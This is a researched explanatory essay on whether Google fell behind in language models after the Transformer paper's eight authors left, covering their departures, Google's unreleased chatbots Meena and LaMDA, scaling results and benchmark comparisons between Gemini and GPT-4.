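# Did Google fall behind in language models after the Transformer authors left?

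## The eight authors and when each left Google, 2017 to 2023

The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced it as a better way to translate text. All eight authors did the work at Google, and all had left by August 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google suddenly looked late in using its own invention. Many people concluded that Google fell behind because the inventors left.

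The conclusion that Google fell behind because the Transformer authors left contains three claims that need different evidence. Google was behind in products if rivals offered the public something that Google did not. It was behind in models if its best language model, released or not, was worse than the best available from any other company at the time. The departures were a cause only if Google would have done better had the authors stayed.

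### What the Transformer changed

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This skill lets it write, answer questions and produce computer code. Before 2017, the usual design for text was the recurrent network, which processes a sentence in order and combines each word with a running summary of everything before it. It can't process the fortieth word until it has processed the first thirty-nine, and useful information from the first word can be lost as the summary is updated.

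Attention does not use the running summary. A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished gives the example "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". To translate "it" correctly, a system has to connect the word with "animal". If the last word were "wide", the system would have to connect "it" with "street".

A Transformer represents each word as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. From each vector it computes three more, the query, the key and the value, using matrices that it learned in training. The query of "it" meets the key of every word in the sentence in a dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), which gives one score per word. The network divides the scores by the square root of the keys' length, because very large scores would stall the training. A function called softmax then turns them into positive weights that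 add up to 1. The new representation of "it" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with keys of length $d_k$, the operation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose that "it" scores 3 with "animal", 1 with "street" and 0 with itself, and ignore the other words. Softmax raises e to each score, giving 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by the total. "Animal" gets 84% of the weight, "street" 11% and "it" 4%. The original design repeats this operation in six stacked layers, so the final word of the sentence can change these weights. One layer can carry "tired" or "wide" into the representation of "it", and a later layer can use that information to favour the right noun. Llion Jones, one of the eight, told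 the Bloomberg columnist that he thought "This is special" as he watched the system do this.

None of these comparisons depends on another, so a processor with thousands of cores can handle every pair of words at once, as one large matrix multiplication. A recurrent network leaves most of those cores idle while it steps through the sentence. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, but for ordinary sentences attention still takes less work. With *n* words and vectors of length *d*, a layer of attention takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*², so for 30 words and the paper's vectors of length 512, attention needs about a seventeenth of the work.

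When a Transformer generates text, a mask hides the later words so that each position uses only what came before. The finished model writes one token at a time, but in training it can predict the next token at every position of a passage at once.

On a standard English-to-German test, Vaswani and colleagues' model scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The previous best, a combination of several models, had scored 26.36 and taken more than three times as many arithmetic operations to train. The new model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Few people outside the field noticed. Shazeer later told Fortune (2024) that the paper came out "to crickets".

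### Size and yardsticks

Efficient parallel training mattered most because it let companies build much larger models. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than ten thousand times as many as the 2017 translation model's.

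Four yardsticks help to place Google's models against the frontier:

- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and it was the usual test of language models from 2021 to 2024. With four options per question, pure guessing scores about 25%.
- The Arena rating comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where users see two models' answers to the same question and vote without knowing which model wrote which. It works like a chess rating, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the decided votes.
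- The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into a single scale and so allows comparisons across years.
- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an independent testing firm's composite score. The firm changes the mix of tests from version to version, and scores from different versions are not comparable.

All four measure models. For products, the evidence is release dates and number of users. The Arena is also limited for the years before 2023 because the public cannot vote on unreleased models, though a laboratory can run MMLU on one and publish the score.

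### The eight and their departures

A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" describes what each author did and states that all eight contributed equally and are listed in random order, although press accounts often call Ashish Vaswani the lead author. Most of the group worked at Google Brain or in the wider Google Research division. Brain was then one of Google's two AI laboratories. In April 2023, Google merged it with the other, London-based DeepMind, to form Google DeepMind.

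The table lists the authors in the order they left. For Parmar, Uszkoreit, Gomez, Kaiser and Polosukhin, the last column gives the posts VentureBeat listed in March 2024, when seven of the eight appeared together at an Nvidia conference. Jones appeared as founder of Sakana AI at a Munich conference in 2026, according to *Llion Jones*, a profile by the organiser, DLD. The two newest entries date from June 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported that Nvidia had hired the team of the start-up Essential AI, including Vaswani, and that Shazeer, who had returned to Google in 2024, had left again for OpenAI.

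| Author | Role in the paper | Left Google | First destination | Later post (date of report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Built the first Transformer models with Vaswani | 2017 | NEAR Protocol (blockchain), co-founder | NEAR Protocol (March 2024) |
| Aidan Gomez | Built the team's main software library with Kaiser | By 2019 | Cohere (language models for businesses), co-founder | Cohere, chief executive (March 2024) |
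| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrence with attention | 2021 | Inceptive (RNA design), co-founder | Inceptive, chief executive (March 2024) |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Built the software library with Gomez | 2021 | OpenAI, researcher | OpenAI, technical staff (March 2024) |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaled attention formula and the use of several attention operations side by side | Late 2021 | Character.AI (chatbots), co-founder | OpenAI (June 2026) |
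| Ashish Vaswani | Built the first Transformer models with Polosukhin | Late 2021 | Adept (AI software), co-founder | Nvidia (June 2026) |
| Niki Parmar | Designed and tuned a great many model variants | Late 2021 | Adept, co-founder | Essential AI, co-founder (March 2024) |
| Llion Jones | Wrote the first codebase and the visualisations | July or August 2023 | Sakana AI (AI research, Tokyo), co-founder | Sakana AI (2026) |

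Polosukhin had left Google by the time "Attention Is All You Need" appeared, and the paper lists a private e-mail address for him instead of a Google one. Gomez worked on the paper at Google Brain while he was a student, and it already lists him at the University of Toronto. Vaswani and Parmar stayed only briefly at Adept before starting Essential AI. BlockTempo reports that Adept was founded in April 2022 and that Vaswani left that December. Goldman (2026), citing people with knowledge of the deal, reports that Vaswani and other members of the Essential AI team joined the Nvidia group behind Nemotron, the company's family of language models.

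Outlets disagree on when Jones left. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Researcher Who Helped Write Landmark Paper Is Leaving Google*, published on July 11, 2023, he confirmed that he would leave later that month. Silicon UK's *Influential Google Researcher Leaves To Co-Found 'Sakana AI'* puts his departure in early August. The few weeks' difference doesn't matter here. Silicon UK also says, more misleadingly, that most of the eight left to found start-ups during the surge of investor interest that ChatGPT set off. Only Jones did, since the other seven left before ChatGPT was released, five of them in 2021.

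### The reasons they gave

Shazeer explained his 2021 decision to leave Google in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published as *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023). He said that after years of improving the design of language models he came to think that scale mattered most. He wanted companies to spend a billion dollars or more on a model instead of a million, but someone first had to show a hugely valuable use, and conversation looked like one. His colleague Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot inside Google that employees loved but the company did not release. Eventually the two decided that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", and they founded Character.AI. The start-up could not spend a billion dollars on a model, at least at first. The one it was serving at the time of the interview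 had cost about $2 million in compute.

Jones told Bloomberg in July 2023 that after "a fantastic decade" it was time for something different. A month later, after the new company was announced, he told CNBC (as quoted by Silicon UK) that bureaucracy at Google had grown until "I just felt like I couldn't get anything done."

Polosukhin, by contrast, was preparing to leave before the Transformer project started, which made him readier than most to take a risk on it, according to the Bloomberg column. He complained that Google "doesn't move unless [an idea is] a billion-dollar business." Gomez, speaking for Cohere to Fortune (2022) nine months before ChatGPT's release, described a gap in the market more than a grievance. He argued that big cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft would probably build custom language software for their largest customers, but did not yet offer developers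 something easy to use.

Founders have an interest in describing a former employer as slow, and Shazeer was speaking to an investor in his company. Even so, Shazeer, Jones and Polosukhin left in three different years and all describe much the same difficulty in turning Google's research into products people could use. Nobody in these accounts complains that the research was weak, and Shazeer thought the unreleased chatbot was very good. If they are right, Google was slow to release products before the authors left, and this helped drive them out, so the popular story has cause and effect at least partly reversed.

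### The departures against OpenAI's dates

The dates contradict the simplest version of the claim, that Google lost its lead when the people who understood the Transformer took it elsewhere. Google published the design in June 2017, including the formulas, layer sizes and training schedule, so any competent laboratory could build one. OpenAI released GPT-1, its first Transformer language model, in June 2018, when six of the eight authors were still at Google. The same six were there when GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020. Kaiser, the only author to join OpenAI in these years, did not arrive until 2021.

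So OpenAI made its early advances from a public paper, without any of the eight authors. People who build a system always know more than they write down, and throughout that period the eight's unwritten knowledge was mostly available to Google and not to OpenAI, yet OpenAI was the company that released GPT-3.

Five of the eight left Google in 2021, and only Jones was still there when ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. Their exits cannot explain GPT-1 or GPT-3, but they could have weakened the models that Google built in 2022 and 2023. Head counts make a large effect look unlikely. The Bloomberg column cites an estimate of 7,133 people working on AI at Google in 2023, against about 150 researchers at OpenAI. But staff numbers are a poor measure of this kind of loss. Axios, writing about the hiring contests of 2026, argued that the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which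 ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other good people. If Google lost that in 2021, the damage should show in the quality of its models from 2022 onward, not only in how late it released them.

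## What Google built and did not release, 2018 to November 2022

Google's researchers kept publishing papers on language models after the Transformer. The table lists the nine most relevant, from 2018 to October 2022. Of the eight Transformer authors, only Shazeer co-wrote any of these papers, and he co-wrote four.

| Model | Paper | Laboratory | What it added | Authors from the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
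| BERT | October 2018 | Google | Learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides | None |
| T5 | October 2019 | Google | Treated every language task as turning one text into another | Shazeer |
| Meena | January 2020 | Google | Held open-ended conversations | None |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | Google | Used only a small part of a huge network for each token | Shazeer |
| Gopher | December 2021 | DeepMind | Reached 280 billion parameters | None |
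| LaMDA | January 2022 | Google | Combined conversation with safety filters and a search tool | Shazeer |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | DeepMind | Showed that smaller models with more data do better | None |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | Reached 540 billion parameters | Shazeer |
| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | Google | Gave PaLM extra training on tasks phrased as instructions | None |

The eight Transformer authors left more behind at Google than the author lists on its later papers show. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, thanked Shazeer for help with Meena. They trained it with Tensor2Tensor, a software library that seven of the eight (all but Polosukhin) had helped to write and that Google kept after they left.

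Shazeer had also left by the time the LaMDA and PaLM papers came out. A footnote in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) marks Shazeer's part as work done while at Google. Google's 2022 models therefore still contained Shazeer's work, so they are weak evidence of how the company would do without it. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla are better evidence, because neither paper lists any of the eight Transformer authors.

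### Exam scores before ChatGPT

OpenAI was ahead at first. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the MMLU exam and reported a score of 43.9% for GPT-3. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

DeepMind then overtook it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported MMLU scores of 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that in March 2022. PaLM scored about 69% roughly a week later.

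The closest comparison with ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It lists MMLU exam scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, and 75.2% for Google's Flan-PaLM. On this exam, Google's best published model was about five points ahead of the best model OpenAI offered the public in November 2022.

Results on other tests in the same report were mixed. PaLM beat GPT-3.5 on reading comprehension (70.8 against 64.1) and tied with it on grade-school science questions, but was far behind at writing short Python programs, solving 26.2% of the problems against 48.1%. These comparisons are rough, since on some tests the models were given different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI also compared GPT-3.5 with the best outside score on each test, so different tests set it against different Google models.

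OpenAI also had a stronger model that it had not yet released. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the model scored 86.4% on MMLU when OpenAI released it the following March. Google's models therefore matched or beat those that other companies had made available, except in coding, but its published results do not show that it was ahead of OpenAI's unreleased work.

### PaLM, Chinchilla and a lesson about size

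PaLM and Chinchilla got almost the same MMLU score at very different cost. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, a figure that *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) also gives, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens:

$$\text{PaLM: } 6 \times (540 \times 10^{9}) \times (780 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24}$$

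$$\text{Chinchilla: } 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

Chinchilla came within two points of PaLM with less than a quarter of the training compute. It also needed much less compute to run, because the compute per generated token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and PaLM has nearly eight times as many.

Most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised that a company with ten times more compute should train a model 5.5 times bigger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Laboratories followed the advice. GPT-3 and Gopher differ greatly in size, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

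Hoffmann and colleagues checked this by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they fixed the compute budget and varied the size of the model. This fixed the product of model size and training tokens, so larger models were trained on fewer tokens. The prediction error (the "loss") was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't learn much and larger ones didn't get enough text. They repeated this at nine budgets and tracked how the best size changed.

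They also fitted a formula to the results, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last one shrinks as the amount of training text grows. A company that only adds parameters soon gains little, because the last term doesn't shrink. The fitted values of α and β are close, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times more compute, a company should train a model about three times as big on about three times as many tokens.

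Part of the earlier error came from the OpenAI team's training schedule, which set large adjustments to the model at first and smaller ones later. The team used the same schedule for every run and took results partway through. A model measured partway through its schedule does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point, so the team's comparison between more data and more parameters was wrong.

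DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text, using the same amount of compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, though Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only these two large runs to compare. The result is usually summarised as about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimises error only for a fixed amount of training compute, and that companies now often use far more tokens per parameter to get small models that are cheap to run.

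PaLM was trained on fewer than 1.5 tokens per parameter. By Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, its compute budget would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. Google published PaLM only about a week after Chinchilla, so the PaLM team must have chosen the model's size well before the result was public. DeepMind belonged to the same parent company, but it was a separate laboratory with its own models, and its merger with Google Brain was still a year away. Google paid for two large training programmes without getting the full benefit of DeepMind's findings. This was a weakness in its position in 2022, unrelated to the departure of the Transformer authors.

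### What OpenAI's training on human feedback added

MMLU tests a model's knowledge in a format that makes it easy to show. The model sees five solved questions and then a new one, and only has to pick the letter of an answer. It doesn't have to work out what a user wants, write clear paragraphs, or use information from earlier messages. Without such examples, a model trained only to predict the next token may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

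OpenAI worked on this problem with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in three steps (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). First, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers from about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

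The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained information that wasn't in the text, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

Training with human feedback did little for exam results. OpenAI later found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the method as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. InstructGPT became the default in OpenAI's paid service that January, and ChatGPT used much the same method for conversation.

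This weakens the case for Flan-PaLM's lead. Google's Flan method also trains a model to follow instructions, but mostly with existing academic tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with an early version of Flan and tested it on requests from OpenAI's customers. InstructGPT's answers beat those of a baseline model 73% of the time, while the Flan version's beat the same baseline only 30% of the time. The judges were OpenAI's own contractors, and the test did not include Flan-PaLM, which is larger and was trained on a wider set of tasks. But the Flan version probably did worse because academic tasks differ from what customers ask for, and that applies to Flan-PaLM too. About 57% of customers' requests were for writing or brainstorming. Only about 6% were for classifying text or answering questions about a given passage, which are much more common in academic collections.

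OpenAI knew this because it had customers. Its contractors had to write many of the first prompts, but its researchers could later take most of them from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT. Google kept LaMDA and PaLM largely in-house and had no comparable supply of user prompts. Releasing products late could therefore make its models worse assistants, even while they scored higher on exams. None of the eight Transformer authors co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so OpenAI's most useful advantage in 2022 did not come from hiring one of them.

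### Meena and LaMDA

Google started building chatbots early. Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began a side project that became Meena. (The Meena paper lists him as Daniel Adiwardana, another part of his full name.) Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

Adiwardana and colleagues asked paid raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If somebody says "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific. The percentages of replies that met each criterion averaged 79% for Meena and 86% for people. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, the best of the other chatbots, each got 56%.

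Meena's lead was wide, but its own developers had designed the measure. The measure rewarded pleasant small talk, and its fixed set of test conversations left out factual questions and simple arithmetic. Meena could also still repeat itself for half a conversation. If Google had released it to the public in 2020, it would have been the best chatbot of its kind, but not an early equivalent of ChatGPT.

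LaMDA came closer. Shazeer joined the project, and the model had 137 billion parameters and used about 13% more training compute than GPT-3. Thoppilan and colleagues also used human feedback, but differently from OpenAI. They trained LaMDA to predict how raters would judge a reply. For each message, it generated several candidates, dropped those with low predicted safety scores, and chose the best of the rest. It could also check its drafts using a search system. Asked about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first wrote that her work had inspired Miró, which is very unlikely because he had been active for decades before her first solo shows. After searching, it replaced the claim with a true one about her background in Japanese flower arrangement.

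Raters found 92% of LaMDA's replies sensible, and they found them more interesting than those of the paid workers used as the human comparison, though the researchers warned that those workers had little reason to be interesting. Facts remained a problem, as known sources supported only 73% of the replies that made a claim about the world. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in a demonstration for schools, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the raters could not trace to a source. The researchers described LaMDA as a recipe for later products rather than a finished product. They tested it on conversation and did not cover most of the writing and editing tasks that OpenAI's customers wanted.

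### Why Google refused to release them

The most detailed account of the refusals is a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023, also available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It relies partly on unnamed people who knew of the discussions, but Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the chatbot, spoke on the record.

In 2020 the Meena team asked to release the model in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Nemade, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer then asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, to offer a public demonstration, and to build the model into the Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but Google did not let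 the public try it.

At its developer conference in May 2021, Google showed two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played Pluto and a paper airplane. According to 9to5Google (2023), the company named the Assistant, Search and its Workspace office software as products that might use such technology. It gave no release date. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, chief executive Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021. This account comes from people other than Shazeer, supports his own explanation, and places the refusals before the departure.

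Google again considered a release, this time for May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer the company later fired after he claimed LaMDA was sentient, said Google dropped the plan when his views caused controversy inside the company.

Google's stated reasons for not releasing its models were offensive output, false answers and damage to its reputation. Offensive output had already forced Microsoft to withdraw a chatbot, Tay, in 2016, after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. Google also had more to lose than a start-up, because most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022 came from advertising next to search results that people trusted.

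Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, defended the decision at a staff meeting in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. Newsio (2022) carries CNBC's report of the meeting. One popular question from employees was whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it already had LaMDA. Dean answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He said the models could invent things, such as that "elephants are the animals that lay the largest eggs or whatever".

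The LaMDA paper had reported the same problem with facts ten months before ChatGPT, when Google's executives did not yet have a reason to describe slowness as caution. ChatGPT had the problem too, and in the same week as the meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users against relying on it for "anything important right now". The two companies had similar evidence about the risks and made opposite decisions. ChatGPT had just passed a million users, while billions of people used Google's search engine, so a wrong answer could do Google far more harm.

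## The gap after ChatGPT and its rival explanations, November 2022 to July 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the New York Times soon reported that Google had declared a "code red". Pichai reportedly told several groups to focus on AI prototypes and commercial products (Business Chief, *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?*).

The first result was Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google announced it on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used an OpenAI model. In Google's own advertisement, a user asked Bard for discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about, and Bard wrongly answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. After reporters pointed out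 the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell more than 7% in a day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Two months earlier, Dean had told employees that Google had more reputation to lose than a small start-up.

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 2023. Measured only by when it offered the public a chatbot, Google was sixteen weeks behind ChatGPT.

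### GPT-4 against PaLM 2

The gap in models opened on March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a week before Google released Bard. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, eleven points above Flan-PaLM, whose score was the best Google had published. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on translated versions of the exam, and in 24 of 26 languages it scored higher than the best earlier models had in English.

Google responded in May with PaLM 2, which scored about 78% on the exam, compared with about 86% for GPT-4. It did worse in users' votes. In the Arena's rankings that month, a version of PaLM 2 came sixth, behind GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude.

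Google could have been withholding a better model in 2022, but it probably wasn't in 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini team's report on Google's next family of models, calls PaLM 2 "our previous best model". So from March 2023 Google was behind in models as well as products.

Part of the difference was training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The central estimate is about eight times PaLM's training compute, and the low end is about three times.

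The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table uses Epoch AI's figures and includes 90% ranges where available.

| Model | Company | Date | Index | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 114.6 | 99–119 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
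| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | February 2024 | 116.7 | 102–121 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.3 | 118–131 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 127 | 121–131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed point |

In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 1.0 Pro scores nine points below GPT-4. The best score was rising by about eight points a year at the time, so the gap equals roughly a year of progress. That overstates Google's lag, because Pro was the middle size of three and the table includes neither PaLM 2 nor the largest Gemini. The score ranges for the early models are also wide enough to overlap.

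OpenAI was ahead of Google in 2023, but it was also ahead of every other laboratory, including those that had not lost anyone who worked on the Transformer. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024.

### The merger and Gemini's 90%

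On April 20, 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind. According to Alba and Love (2023), Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, took charge of the new Google DeepMind, and Dean gave up management to become chief scientist.

The merged laboratory announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google advertised an MMLU score of 90.0% for Ultra, above the 89.8% that the exam's creators had estimated for human experts. GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, but under a different testing method.

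GPT-4's 86.4% came from the usual five-example method. Google had Ultra answer each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time (a "chain of thought"). If enough of the attempts agreed on an answer, Google used it; otherwise, it used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without reasoning first. The Gemini team chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

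Suppose the required level is 60%. If 24 of the 32 attempts choose B, the answer is B. If the attempts split 12, 11 and 9, no letter reaches 60%, and the model's immediate guess is used instead. This method can score higher than always taking the most common answer or always taking the immediate guess, if the model reasons well when its attempts agree and guesses better than it reasons when they don't.

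The Gemini team ran GPT-4 through the same procedures, and the results appear in the report's appendix:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common answer among 32 attempts | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Most common answer if enough attempts agree, otherwise the immediate answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra beat GPT-4 only with the method that Google advertised. Ultra scored five points higher with that method than with simple voting, while GPT-4's score did not change. With the other two methods, GPT-4 was level or slightly ahead. GPT-4 scored 84.2% when Google tested it and 86.4% when OpenAI did, which suggests that the test set-up alone can produce a difference of two points.

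The Gemini team acknowledged that such scores can be fragile. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, a hundred extra training steps on web text linked to the test's training set raised Ultra's score to 96.0%, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. The team left that result out of its main comparison. On recent American mathematics competitions, whose problems were less likely to have appeared in the training text, Ultra solved 32% of the problems and GPT-4 30%.

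Google arguably roughly matched GPT-4 in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released it. Gemini Ultra reached paying users only in February 2024, a year and a half after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

### Gemini 1.5 and the first of August

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro that same February. It could take in up to a million tokens at once, compared with about 32,000 for Gemini 1.0, which put Google ahead of its rivals in input length. The Decoder's *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market* reported that by May the model scored 85.9% on MMLU with the usual method and beat the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 16 of 19 text tests. Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024)* gives it 127 points, one behind GPT-4o and three behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

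In January 2024, Bard, running on a version of Gemini Pro, rose to second place in the Arena, above the original GPT-4, although unlike many of its competitors it could search the web.

On August 1, 2024, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for testing, and it ranked first in ratings based on user votes. OODA Loop lists ratings of 1300 for Gemini, 1286 for GPT-4o and 1271 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A week later, two Google product managers confirmed in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) that it had ranked first for both text and images. Its 14-point lead over GPT-4o was narrow, equivalent to winning about 52% of decided votes, and the ratings measure what users like.

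The date of Google's lead in the Arena matters more than the margin, because on August 1, 2024, when Google had the top-rated model, it employed none of the eight Transformer authors. Jones had left a year earlier, and Google didn't announce Shazeer's return, part of a deal with Character.AI, until August 2. Google could evidently catch up without them, though it might have caught up sooner with them. Whether it would have depends on why it fell behind.

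### Caution about reputation

Google's leaders mostly blame caution. At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, Pichai gave "credit to OpenAI" for going first and said Google had been making progress with its own chatbot, NDTV reported. He said that in a different world, Google would probably have launched it a few months later. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2024 that Google had been "too timid to deploy" its language models (Benzinga, *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*). In a talk at Stanford in December 2025, he said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner transcript, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025).

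The explanation that Google held back out of caution flatters the company, and Google's version of it has become firmer with time. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) describes Pichai arguing by April 2026 that Google had not missed the chatbot wave but had chosen to wait. That does not fit well with his statement in October 2025 that "we hadn't quite gotten it to the level" at which people would have accepted it from Google, which sounds at least partly like an unfinished product. Still, Google had refused to release Meena and LaMDA well before it had a late launch to excuse. Caution is the best-documented explanation for why Google had not released a chatbot.

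Caution does much less to explain PaLM 2. A company that is nervous about releasing models can still train excellent ones. Because of its caution, Google lacked the real user requests that OpenAI used to train its assistants, but that would hurt its Arena rating more than its score on a multiple-choice exam. In the same Stanford talk, Brin also admitted that after publishing the Transformer paper, Google "didn't take it all that seriously" and didn't necessarily invest in scaling up the compute.

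### Fear for search advertising

The second possible explanation is financial. A chatbot that gives one good answer leaves less room for advertisements than a list of search results, and each answer costs more to compute. The podcast Acquired (2025) opens its history of Google's AI with this kind of dilemma, describing a company that makes giant margins on every unit it sells in one of the largest markets in the world. Such a company has a lot to lose from a better substitute, even one it invented.

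Google had a real incentive to protect its main business, but no insider in these accounts says that this decided anything. The closest evidence is from March 2023, when the head of Bard assured employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search", as reported by Mollman (2023) in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. Google may have been protecting that business, but it may just as easily not have wanted people to use Bard for looking up facts after losing $100 billion over one wrong answer.

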